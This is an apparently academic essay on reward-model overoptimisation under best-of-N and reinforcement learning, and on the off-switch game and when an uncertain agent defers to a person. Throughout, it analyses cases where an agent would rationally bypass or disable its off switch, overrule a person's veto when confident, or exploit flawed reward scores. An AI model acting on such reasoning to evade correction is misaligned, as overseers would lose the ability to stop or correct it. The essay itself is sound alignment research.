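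Selecting for higher scores can fail even when errors have light tails, if the size of the error depends on the true value. Suppose true values are standard normal, and the score is exact for every option worth more than 1 or less than −1. For options in between, the score has a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. An error of 6 is far more likely than a true value of 6, because it is only three standard deviations from the mean instead of six. The highest scores therefore come almost entirely from the in-between options, and the average true value of the selected options stays below 1 however high a score we require.

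Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, analyse best-of-*N* selection, where a system generates *N* responses and returns the one with the highest score. They assume the true reward has a limited range. In the first three rows of the table below, the error is independent of the true reward.

| Error in the score | True reward of the selected response as *N* grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
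| Laplace, with exponential tails | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the average, even if it rises first |
| Normal, but widest at one level of true reward | Approaches that level, even if it is below average |

With heavy-tailed errors that are independent of true reward, the person thus loses the benefit of searching, but in the limit the result is no worse than a random pick. Errors that grow wider as true reward falls, the case in the last row, can do more harm. Gui and colleagues simulated six such settings. In four of them, true reward clearly declined as *N* grew, and in the worst it fell below that of a random pick. One of the failing scores still ranked pairs of responses correctly 83 per cent of the time.

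### Why a small average error is not enough

Developers commonly check a reward model by its average accuracy on responses like those it was trained on. But optimisation selects responses that the model scores unusually highly, and these may be so rare in the test data that errors on them barely affect the average.

Suppose almost all of a language model's responses to a prompt are worth 0.5 and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in 10,000 is worth 0, but the reward model gives it a score of 1. The mean squared error is only 0.0001, and a test on 1,000 random responses would miss the flaw about nine times in ten. If the system picks the highest-scoring of ten responses, it returns a bad one about 0.1 per cent of the time. If it picks from 10,000, it does so 63 per cent of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.18. With 100,000 responses, the system almost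 always returns a bad one.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general limit. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the original language model, written π₀. Let π* be a better policy that we would like to match, and define its coverage coefficient as

C = E[π*(*y*) / π₀(*y*)]

where the average is over responses *y* from π*. The coefficient is large when π* often gives responses that the original model rarely does. For any method of selecting responses, there are cases in which the result falls short of π* by at least

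¼ · √(C · ε²)

If ε² is 0.0001, this is 0.025 when C is 100 but 0.25 when C is 10,000. The same training error therefore allows a larger loss when good responses are rare in the original model's output.

Gui and colleagues describe the problem for best-of-*N* with a single curve. Let Q(*u*) be the average true reward of responses whose score is at quantile *u*, so that Q(0.99) describes responses that outscore 99 per cent of the others. The average true reward of the selected response is then

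V(*N*) = ∫₀¹ Q(*u*) · *N* *u*^(*N*−1) d*u*

The weight *N* *u*^(*N*−1) shifts towards the highest percentiles as *N* grows. When *N* is 64, about half of it lies above the 99th percentile. Judging whether a larger *N* is safe therefore requires knowing how Q behaves at the very top, where ordinary test data are sparsest.

### Experiments with learned reward models

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how quickly optimising a learned proxy stops being useful. Having people judge every result would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. They then optimised language models against the proxies, using either best-of-*n* selection or reinforcement learning, and scored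 the results with the gold model.

The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, they fitted two curves to the gold score:

- best-of-*n*: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: R(*d*) = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The best-of-*n* curve is a parabola that peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to its starting level at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this form using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it predicted later results well up to *n* = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score began to fall only after more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

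The optimiser's curse alone can't explain the fall. With independent normal errors, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, even if the gain is smaller than it appears. Gao and colleagues call this shortfall regressional Goodhart. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, which occurs when optimisation produces responses unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. Kwa and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion from two open reward models. They found that the scores of ordinary responses seemed to have light tails, so they suspect the fall happens because errors are related to true value.

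Later work found similar declines in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of true reward. Huang and colleagues used best-of-*N* on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that accuracy rose and then fell as *N* grew.

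True reward doesn't always decline as optimisation increases. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four patterns: it may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They conclude that it changes direction at most once under best-of-*n*. Gui and colleagues' theorem allows it to change direction as many times as Q does. Unless Q has a single peak, then, a developer who sees true reward start to fall can't be sure that a larger *n* won't help.

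To measure how common the decline is, Gui and colleagues also tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with known correct answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct at least as often as the average response. The six exceptions were all in programming. Accuracy with Eurus-RM-7B peaked when there were only two programs to choose from and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three other models, accuracy fell as soon as there were two programs to choose from. These included Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of the four, which lost 7.6 points. Pools of 32 are too small to reveal flaws that appear only in one response in thousands.

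A test with 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems gave a more ambiguous result. Accuracy showed no statistically clear decline when the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored each answer together with its question. When it scored the answer alone, accuracy peaked at *N* = 4 and had fallen by 6 points at *N* = 256. But the fall was no longer clear when the researchers masked the question and kept the usual chat format, so the change of format may have contributed to the 6-point fall.

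Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with newer models to measure how much additional data helps. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and tried best-of-*N* with *N* up to 8,192. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this fitted the results far better than growth with the square root of the number of comparisons, but only slightly better than growth with the logarithm. The pattern also held when noise reversed a third of the labels.

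Aouad and colleagues explain this slow growth with a model in which true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If *M* is the number of comparisons, *p* the share of responses relevant to a given prompt, and *K* the limit on KL divergence, the gain over the original model is at most

σ · √(2 · min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)})

In the model, comparisons provide information only about the responses they include, and *M* comparisons include at most 2*M* responses. The gain can't exceed the gain from picking the best of the relevant ones, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. If the data limit the gain, doubling this ceiling requires going from 1,000 relevant responses to about a trillion. Optimisation should therefore increase only slowly with data. For best-of-*N*, *K* is roughly log *N* − 1, so *N* should grow at most roughly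 in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons.

All these experiments measure true reward with answer keys or another model's judgement. Gao and colleagues point out that people's labels can also differ from what they want, for instance when they choose a response that only appears to do what they intended. Their experiment leaves out this source of error, so optimisation against real preferences could go wrong sooner than the curves suggest.

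### When the harm stays bounded

With independent normal errors, more search never lowers the expected true value, and an agent that knows the size of its errors can also predict that value correctly. Heavy-tailed errors need a different precaution, and Kwa and colleagues note that developers can prevent the catastrophic outcome by limiting the range of the reward. But this can introduce a new error if the real stakes have no such limit. For example, a share-trading agent whose reward has a limited range would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

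Choosing from fewer responses limits the damage from rare flaws in the score. Gui and colleagues show that if a score is wrong only in its top fraction δ, the flaw changes the expected true reward of the response selected from *N* candidates by at most *N*δ times the range of possible rewards. When the flaw affects one response in 10,000, it can lower the expected true reward of the best of 100 by at most 1 per cent of the range. But a developer has to know how rare the flaw is to use this bound, and limiting the search also gives up some of its benefit.

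When a proxy omits things that people value, the harm is bounded if those things can't fall very far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. In Alice's case, the assistant could look for more luxury only among hotels at least as quiet as her usual one. But it is hard to instruct a robot to keep an attribute fixed if nobody has thought to mention that attribute.

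The person could instead update the proxy as the robot works. This fails in the worst case, where the robot destroys a great deal of something the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the person can do no better than switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it gives up attributes the proxy omits only to free resources for the ones it includes. If the person puts in the proxy whatever currently matters most to them per unit of resources, small improvements in it then make them better off. In the table of luxury and quiet, Alice would begin with a proxy for luxury and stop the assistant or change the proxy when both reached 0.

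This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to notice and respond. It must also let them change the proxy or switch the robot off. A robot that treats its current proxy as everything the person wants has no reason to allow either, since both would lower the score it expects.

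## The off-switch game: why an uncertain agent has reason to defer

Omohundro's argument implies that an agent with a fixed goal has a reason to keep people away from its off switch. In Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. Hadfield-Menell recalled on the podcast AXRP (2021) that when Russell spoke to AI researchers about these risks, they often brought up turning the system off but seemed to miss this incentive. The Berkeley group designed the off-switch game to demonstrate the incentive in the simplest model they could think of, and to find out when an agent would leave the switch alone.

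### The moves and the payoffs

The agent is considering one action, such as booking the expensive hotel. The action is worth U to the person, and switching the agent off is worth 0. The person knows U, but the agent has only a belief about it. The agent moves first and has the three options in the table. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing her, such as disabling the switch.

| Agent's move | Payoff if she would allow the action | Payoff if she would stop it |
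|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Proposes and waits | U | 0 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs are the person's, and the agent shares them, since this is an assistance game.

In the off-switch game, the agent decides whether the person gets a say. When Filan asked why the person doesn't just turn the agent off, Hadfield-Menell answered that the researchers wanted to measure the agent's incentive to accept oversight, so the model had to include an option with no oversight. The agent can also switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell (2021) explains in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that this option rules out a degenerate solution in which the agent's goal is in effect to be off and it leaves the switch alone only because it needs the person to press it.

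The model assumes that the person can't write down her utility function and give it to the agent, so the agent still has something to learn when the game begins. The agent may also be missing a fact about the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with perfect knowledge of someone's utility function could still choose an action that she knows to be disastrous. For example, if Alice refuses a hotel because she has just heard that her meeting has moved to another city, even an assistant that knows her tastes exactly can learn from her refusal.

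### Measuring the incentive to defer

Let q(*u*) be the probability that the person allows an action worth *u* to her. Proposing and waiting is then worth E[q(U) · U], because the agent gets U when she allows the action and 0 when she doesn't. If the agent doesn't defer, the best it can do is to act, which is worth E[U], or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Its incentive to defer is the difference:

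Δ = E[q(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Subtracting the larger of two numbers leaves the smaller of two differences, so we can also write this as

Δ = min{E[−U · (1 − q(U))], E[U · q(U)]}

The agent gains E[−U · (1 − q(U))] by deferring instead of acting. This gain comes only from cases where the person stops the action, and it is positive if the actions she stops are bad for her on balance. The agent gains E[U · q(U)] by deferring instead of switching itself off, and this gain comes only from cases where she allows the action. The agent prefers deferring to both alternatives when both gains are positive.

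Now suppose the person is rational, meaning that she allows the action if U is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. The two gains become

- over acting: E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0)
- over switching off: E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0)

Neither gain can be negative, since each is a probability times an average of positive numbers. The incentive to defer is the smaller of the two gains, so it can't be negative either. If the agent gives some probability to the action being good for the human and some to its being bad, both gains are positive and deferring is strictly the best move.

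For Alice's hotel, with a value anywhere from −40 to 60, deferring gains 8 over booking and 18 over doing nothing, so the incentive to defer is 8. This is the value of information from Good's theorem, where the information is Alice's yes or no. The agent learns only whether U is positive or negative, but that is enough to decide whether to act.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' account, the agent reasons that if the person lets it continue, the action must be good for her, and if she switches it off, the action must have been bad and it is better off stopping. This reasoning holds even for an agent that is 99.9 per cent sure the action is good, because deferring still avoids a loss in the remaining 0.1 per cent of cases.

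### How quickly the incentive shrinks

The proof establishes that the incentive is positive but not that it is large. Suppose the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that μ is not negative. With a rational person, the incentive is then

Δ = σ · φ(μ/σ) − μ · Φ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. The table gives the result for a mean of 1.

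| Standard deviation | Chance that the action is bad | Average harm if it is bad | Incentive to defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 1.28 | 0.396 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.06 | 0.000002 |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 removes about 95 per cent of the incentive, because bad outcomes become much rarer and those that remain are milder. The incentive also falls as the mean moves away from 0. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 0.40 when the mean is 0, 0.083 when the mean is 1 and 0.008 when the mean is 2. A mean of −1 gives the same incentive as a mean of 1, except that the agent would then compare deferring with switching itself off.

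An overconfident agent therefore underestimates the value of the person's veto by a much larger factor than it underestimates its own uncertainty. If the evidence supports a standard deviation of 1 but the agent believes 0.5, it values the veto at 0.004, about a twentieth of what it is worth. The theorem still applies, so the agent defers when deferring has no downside, but almost any reason to avoid waiting would outweigh such a small incentive.

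### An agent that is certain

Suppose next that the agent is sure that the action is worth exactly *u*. The averages disappear from the definition, which leaves

Δ = q(*u*) · *u* − max{*u*, 0}

If *u* is positive, the incentive to defer equals −*u* · (1 − q(*u*)), the expected loss from the person sometimes stopping a good action. If *u* is negative, it equals *u* · q(*u*), the expected loss from her sometimes allowing a bad one. Neither expression can be positive. The incentive is zero only if she never makes the wrong choice, and then the agent is indifferent between deferring and doing what it would otherwise do. If *u* is 10 and she wrongly stops the action 1 per cent of the time, the incentive is −0.1, so the agent bypasses her.

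The original paper appears to swap the two cases of this result. As printed, an agent with no uncertainty would have an incentive to defer of zero or more however badly the person chose, which contradicts the claim the result is meant to prove. Hadfield-Menell's dissertation gives the cases in the right order.

All of this holds even if the agent's certainty is unjustified. If it is sure that the hotel is worth 10 to Alice, but the room would make her miserable, it still treats her refusal as a mistake.

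Uncertainty alone doesn't give an agent a reason to defer. Suppose the switch works at random, allowing the action with the same probability *p* whatever U is. Deferring is then worth *p* · E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting, so deferring can't beat the better of the two, however uncertain the agent is.

Hadfield-Menell therefore said on AXRP that an agent has reason to defer only if it is uncertain how to evaluate its action and knows that the person's behaviour carries information about the answer. He thinks this explains why Soares and colleagues could at best make their agent indifferent to its shutdown button. As he reads their model, the agent can't learn anything more about its utility function, so a press of the button gives it no useful information.

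### A person who makes mistakes

Real people sometimes stop good actions and allow bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a noisily rational person, whose probability of allowing an action worth *u* is

q(*u*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*u*/β))

The number β measures how error-prone she is. As β approaches 0, she becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows, her choices become closer to random. When β is 1, she wrongly stops about 27 per cent of actions worth 1, but less than 1 per cent of actions worth 5.

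If the agent's belief is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[q′(U)] − |μ| · P(C)

Here C stands for a correction, in which the person overrules what the agent would have done without her. She stops the agent if μ is positive, because it would have acted, and tells it to go ahead if μ is negative, because it would have switched itself off.

The formula comes from a property of the normal distribution. For a normal variable X with mean μ and variance σ², and any smooth function *f* that doesn't grow too fast,

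E[X · *f*(X)] = μ · E[*f*(X)] + σ² · E[*f*′(X)]

Setting *f* = q gives the value of deferring. When μ is positive, acting is worth μ. Subtracting μ from the value of deferring leaves σ² · E[q′(U)] − μ · (1 − E[q(U)]), where 1 − E[q(U)] is the probability that she stops the action.

The agent would expect to lose |μ| · P(C) if corrections came at the same rate but were independent of U. Their dependence on U gives it an expected gain of σ² · E[q′(U)], where the slope q′(*u*) measures how much more likely she is to allow the action when its value rises slightly. The gain grows with σ² because a person who can tell good actions from bad helps most when the agent can't. If the slope is negative on average, so that she tends to stop actions more often as they get better, the agent should never defer to her.

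For a noisily rational person, the average slope is

E[q′(U)] = (1/β) · E[q(U) · (1 − q(U))]

The gain is therefore small if β is large, since her choices then hardly depend on what the action is worth. It is also small if the agent can already predict her answer. If she will almost certainly say yes, for example, q(U) · (1 − q(U)) is close to 0 and the agent learns very little from her answer.

Suppose the mean is 1 and β is 1. If the agent's standard deviation is 1, it expects to gain 0.178 from the person's knowledge and lose 0.303 from her corrections, so the incentive is −0.125 and it acts without her. If its standard deviation is 2, it expects to gain 0.562 and lose 0.352, so the incentive is 0.210 and it waits. The person is equally error-prone in both cases. If she were perfectly rational, the agent would have a reason to wait in both.

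An agent whose average estimate is exactly 0 defers to any noisily rational person, however many mistakes she makes. It has no preference between acting and switching off, so it loses nothing by letting her choose.

### The toddler in the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the opposite extreme with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about its goal, which is to drive there safely, and a toddler would struggle to understand a driving problem, let alone respond to it properly. They add that the argument rests on the child's limited reasoning, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

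Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car believes driving on is worth 10, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the toddler's β is 20. The child would press the button about 38 per cent of the time, at an expected loss of 3.78. The information in the child's choice is worth only 0.01, so the car should not offer the switch. For an adult passenger whose β is 1, the incentive to defer is about −0.0007. The car still has a slight reason to bypass the adult, because it is so certain that driving on is right, but it would lose almost nothing by leaving the switch in reach.

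A competent adult can also be in the toddler's position for a few seconds. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a distracted driver needs time to switch back to the road, and until then may make worse choices than the car would by relying on its best guess.

### Other beliefs and other kinds of mistake

Normally distributed beliefs and noisy rationality make the algebra easier, but they are often unrealistic. Alice might love the expensive hotel or hate it, with little in between, and she might refuse good rooms far more often than she accepts bad ones. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) aimed to replace both assumptions with a more general treatment in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*.

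They use the fact that the person has only two options, so a mistake always means choosing the opposite of what is best for her. They can therefore treat an error-prone person as a perfectly rational one who sometimes has the opposite utility function. This leaves four cases, since the action is good or bad for her and she judges it rightly or wrongly. The agent doesn't know which case it is in, but it needs only five numbers to decide what to do:

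- *p*, the probability that the action is good for her
- *g*, its average value to her if it is good
- *h*, its average harm to her if it is bad
- *r*₁, the probability that she allows it if it is good
- *r*₂, the probability that she stops it if it is bad

Deferring is then worth *p* · *r*₁ · *g* − (1 − *p*) · (1 − *r*₂) · *h*. This is better than acting if

(1 − *p*) · *r*₂ · *h* > *p* · (1 − *r*₁) · *g*

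In words, the harm she prevents by stopping bad actions must exceed the benefit she blocks by stopping good ones. (The theorem as printed has *r*₂ where it should have 1 − *r*₂, but its proof has the right expression.) The agent must also compare deferring with switching itself off. Deferring is better if *p* · *r*₁ · *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) · (1 − *r*₂) · *h*.

For Alice's room, *p* is 0.6, *g* is 30 and *h* is 20. Suppose she turns down 70 per cent of bad rooms but also 10 per cent of good ones, perhaps because the price startles her. Her refusals prevent an expected harm of 5.6 and lose an expected benefit of 1.8, so asking is worth 3.8 more than booking without asking. If she turned down more than about 31 per cent of good rooms, the assistant would do better to book without asking.

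The five numbers are not always enough, although Wängberg and colleagues say that their result covers any pattern of mistakes. The numbers don't show whether Alice's mistakes involve large amounts or small ones. Suppose good rooms are equally likely to be worth 10 or 50 to her, and she always accepts a room worth 50 but accepts one worth 10 only half the time. On average she accepts 75 per cent of good rooms, and their average value is 30, so the formula gives her choices among good rooms a value of 22.5. The true figure is 27.5, because she turns down only rooms worth 10. The formula therefore undervalues asking someone whose mistakes are mostly about small things, which is how a noisily rational person behaves. The original definition of the incentive, with q(U) inside the average, gives the correct value here and works for any belief.

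Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the game as cooperative, since both players aim for what is good for the person, but Wängberg and colleagues treat it as non-cooperative, because the agent and the person can disagree about what that is. An agent that considers her too irrational to judge what is good for her will prefer not to leave the decision to her, even though its purpose is to serve her.

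### How much doubt to build in

Uncertainty can make an agent defer, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that making it as uncertain as possible has a drawback. In their model, a designer programs an agent for a customer she has never met. She knows from market research how customers in general value the action, and each customer gives the agent a noisy indication of how much they value it. The designer can make the agent more uncertain by having it treat these indications as noisier than they are.

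"The Off-Switch Game" varies the agent's uncertainty and calculates the average value the agent produces for customers. The incentive to defer keeps rising with the agent's uncertainty, but the value peaks when that uncertainty matches that of the true Bayesian posterior.

The earlier example with a mean of 1 and a β of 1 shows why. An agent acts if it believes the standard deviation is 1 and waits if it believes the standard deviation is 2. The table shows what the person actually gets on average.

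| Standard deviation the evidence supports | Agent believes 1 and acts | Agent believes 2 and waits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.21 |

The overconfident agent forgoes 0.21 because it ignores someone who could have helped, and the underconfident agent forgoes 0.13 because it listens to someone whose mistakes outweigh her knowledge. An agent with the correct belief picks the better move in each row, so no other belief can do better on average.

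Extra doubt does more harm as the agent's options multiply, because the person can veto only the action it proposes. In the earlier case of ten scored hotels, with standard normal true values and errors, suppose that Alice's veto is perfectly rational. If the assistant proposes the hotel with the highest score, the result is worth about 1.1 to her on average. If it doubts the scores so much that it ignores them, it proposes a hotel at random. Alice then refuses half of the proposals, and the result is worth only 0.4 on average. If there were only one hotel to propose, she would lose nothing from the assistant's doubt.

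Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern in their simulations, where the designer had to give up more value to give an agent with more options the same minimum incentive to defer. They expect oversight to be harder to secure as AI systems face more complex decisions. They advise designers to represent the real uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident agent is difficult to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

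### The premises of the argument

The agent chooses according to its own beliefs, so it will defer if it believes that its situation fits the model. Whether the person benefits depends on whether those beliefs are true. The argument that an uncertain agent has reason to defer needs these premises:

1. **The agent aims at what is good for the person, as her own utility function measures it.** Uncertainty about some other goal would give it no reason to consult her. *Corrigibility Transformation* makes the same point about the off-switch result: *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls building an agent with this aim a difficult open problem.
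2. **The agent gives some probability to the action being good for her and some to its being worse than switching off.** *The Veto Variable* (2026) requires this uncertainty to be calibrated, since the incentive weakens in an overconfident agent.
3. **Her choice carries enough information about the action's value.** The harm she prevents must be greater than the benefit she blocks, and what she allows must be good for her on balance. She may fall short of this if the agent knows things that she doesn't. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even aligned agents to resist shutdown.
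4. **The agent has no better way to get the same information.** Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might otherwise disable its switch, learn what the action is worth, and only then decide. In the example with a mean, standard deviation and β of 1, this would be worth 1.08 to the agent, compared with 0.87 for deferring and 1 for acting at once.
5. **Asking is free and leaves the value of the action unchanged.** The game has no charge for her attention and no penalty for delay.
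6. **The agent takes whichever move has the highest expected value for her.**

If all six hold, the agent proposes the action and leaves the off switch alone.

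## When the person's answer is unreliable or expensive

The off-switch argument assumes that the person's yes or no matches what she wants and costs nothing to get. Neth objects that some rational agents would avoid the answer even if it were free, and that the answer can mislead an agent that does want it. Misleading answers are the simpler problem, because even an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs perfectly may not defer if the answer can mislead it.

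### How small an error is enough

Alice's assistant might mishear her over a bad line. She might also lie about what she wants, deceive herself about it, or answer strategically. Neth returns to the assistant that is 90 per cent sure she wants the expensive hotel, with a value spread evenly between −10 and 90, and supposes that her answer is wrong with probability *e* whatever she wants. If she wants the room, it is worth 45 on average and she approves it with probability 1 − *e*. If she doesn't, it costs her 5 on average and she approves it with probability *e*. Deferring is then worth

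0.9 × (1 − *e*) × 45 − 0.1 × *e* × 5 = 40.5 − 41*e*

Booking without asking is worth 40, so the assistant stops deferring once *e* exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent.

If the range is −40 to 60 instead, the same calculation gives 18 − 26*e* for deferring, against 10 for booking. The assistant now defers until Alice's answers are wrong about 31 per cent of the time. When the value is uniform from −*m* to *n*, and *n* is larger than *m*, the threshold is

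*m*² / (*m*² + *n*²)

An agent that is more confident of a good outcome tolerates far fewer mistakes from the person. If its confidence is unjustified, it will overrule her because of a small error rate that it should have accepted.

In the table, the evidence supports a range of −40 to 60, but the assistant believes the range is −10 to 90. It therefore values booking without asking at 40, when the correct figure is 10.

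| Alice's error rate | Value of deferring, by its own belief | What it does | Value of deferring, on the evidence | Value forgone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40.1 | defers | 17.7 | 0 |
| 5% | 38.5 | books | 16.7 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 32.3 | books | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| 35% | 26.2 | books | 8.9 | 0 |

Too much doubt can also do harm when the person's answers are unreliable. An unnecessary question to someone who answers correctly wastes only the effort of asking, but a wrong answer that the assistant must follow can block a good action. Suppose an action's value lies between −10 and 90, but the assistant believes it lies between −40 and 60. The assistant will defer to Alice, who is wrong 30 per cent of the time, and get an average of 28.2 instead of the 40 it would get by acting without asking.

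Neth assumes the same error rate for large and small stakes, which may overstate the harm from mistakes. If Alice were noisily rational, she would mostly make mistakes about rooms she was nearly indifferent to. In the case with the 1.2 per cent threshold, she could then answer wrongly about 8 per cent of the time before the assistant would do better to book without asking her.

Neth doubts that designing the agent to ignore the possibility of misleading answers would work. An agent that thought people never mislead anyone would do badly at many real tasks, so few people would deploy it. He gives the example of the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other.

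### Hearing an answer and being bound by it

Neth explains that this is consistent with Good's theorem, under which free information never makes a decision worse in expectation, because deferring differs from learning. An agent that only learns the answer can still choose any of its original options, whereas one that defers must follow the answer, so it gains information but loses the option of booking after a no.

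Suppose the assistant believes the room's value to Alice is between −10 and 90, and Alice's answer is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Deferring to her is worth 39.7, slightly less than the 40 from booking without asking. Hearing her answer and then deciding would also be worth exactly 40, because the assistant would book either way. After a no, there is an 84 per cent chance that she really dislikes the room. But the room is worth −5 to her on average if she dislikes it and 45 if she doesn't, so booking it still has an expected value of 2.8.

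An assistant like this has no reason to either avoid Alice's answer or follow it. The distinction between avoiding and following made no difference in the original game, because the agent would have chosen to obey every answer anyway.

Neth considers the reply that a good assistant should behave this way, because overruling Alice serves her better if her no is probably a slip and the slip would have bad consequences. *The Veto Variable* cites a related finding by Milli and colleagues that when a person is not perfectly rational, an agent that acts on her inferred preferences can do better for her than one that follows her orders literally.

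Neth accepts this reasoning when the agent's prior is reasonable, but he worries that it undermines the purpose of the off-switch game, which was to spare designers from having to specify people's preferences correctly. If the agent may overrule an answer it finds implausible, its deference depends on its prior over those preferences, and Neth thinks a good prior is probably as hard to specify as a good reward function.

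To show what this could lead to, he borrows an example from Russell in which an agent's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. The agent is fairly confident that people would accept this and suspects that their answer might mislead it, so it goes ahead without asking.

The error rate at which the agent stops deferring to the person depends on how bad the action could be compared with how good it could be. Raising the stakes equally on both sides doesn't change it, so if every value in the hotel case were a million times larger, the threshold would still be 1.2 per cent. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that a plan is worth 10 and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is worth −10. It stops deferring when the person's error rate exceeds 1 per cent. If the unlikely outcome is instead worth −500, the agent should defer to someone who is wrong up to a third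 of the time. An agent will therefore accept quite unreliable answers to avoid a disaster, but only if its prior includes that disaster.

Neth grants that agents might still defer in almost all cases. But he argues that a single failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, and that misleading answers are too common for anyone to assume failures would be rare. He doesn't estimate how often failures would occur.

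### Agents that would rather not know

Neth's other objection applies to agents that don't maximise expected utility. One alternative is the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which lets an agent pay special attention to bad outcomes. The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of getting at least that much. Suppose the weight is the square of that chance and the possible outcomes are −10, 0 and 10. The score of an option is then

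−10 + 10 × P(at least 0)² + 10 × P(at least 10)²

Suppose a booking is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and Alice's answer is wrong 20 per cent of the time. Asking is worth 3 to an agent that maximises expected utility. The risk-weighted agent scores asking at −10 + 8.1 + 1.6 = −0.3, so it prefers to do nothing, which scores 0.

If this agent happened to hear a yes, it would become 80 per cent sure that the room was good, and booking would score 2.8, so it would book. It avoids the question because it foresees that it would act on a yes that might be false.

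The same rule can make an agent act without asking. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that the room is worth 10, and Alice is wrong 12 per cent of the time. Booking at once scores 6.2, while asking first scores 6.03, because Alice might mistakenly say no and the agent would obey.

Neth's second example is an agent with imprecise beliefs. It uses a range of probabilities because it lacks the evidence for exact ones. Such agents often avoid options with unclear odds, which can make them refuse free information too.

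Neth thinks designers might have good reasons to build both kinds of agent, since many people care about risk and ambiguity and may want their assistants to do the same. A referee suggested that we could choose not to build such agents if they are dangerous. Neth considers this reasonable but thinks giving them up would be a significant loss.

Neither kind of agent has a reason to avoid asking someone whose answers are always right. Deferring to her turns out at least as well as booking or doing nothing, whatever the room is worth to her, so even a very cautious agent can accept it. This part of the objection therefore also depends on misleading answers.

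Neth's remaining argument is that an agent unsure how it will update its beliefs sometimes has reason to refuse free information, even if the answers aren't misleading. But the situations in which it refuses may be strange. The agent's doubt also matters less if the person's answer takes effect automatically, as when she presses a switch, because the agent can't misread the switch and so has less reason to fear what it would do afterward.

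### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

A perfectly rational person can still give a poor answer if she lacks facts that the agent has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) let the person and the agent each have private information. They show that the agent may do better by not waiting for her answer, even though it shares her goals and she makes no errors in reasoning.

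In one example, a person wants to delete some files and the agent has written code to do it. Only she knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the agent knows whether the code is of an older or a newer type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 (crashes the computer) |
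| Version 2.0 | −1 (fails harmlessly) | 5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the person learns nothing about the code from the request. On version 1.0 she expects −1 and refuses, and on version 2.0 she expects 2 and approves. The average result is 1.

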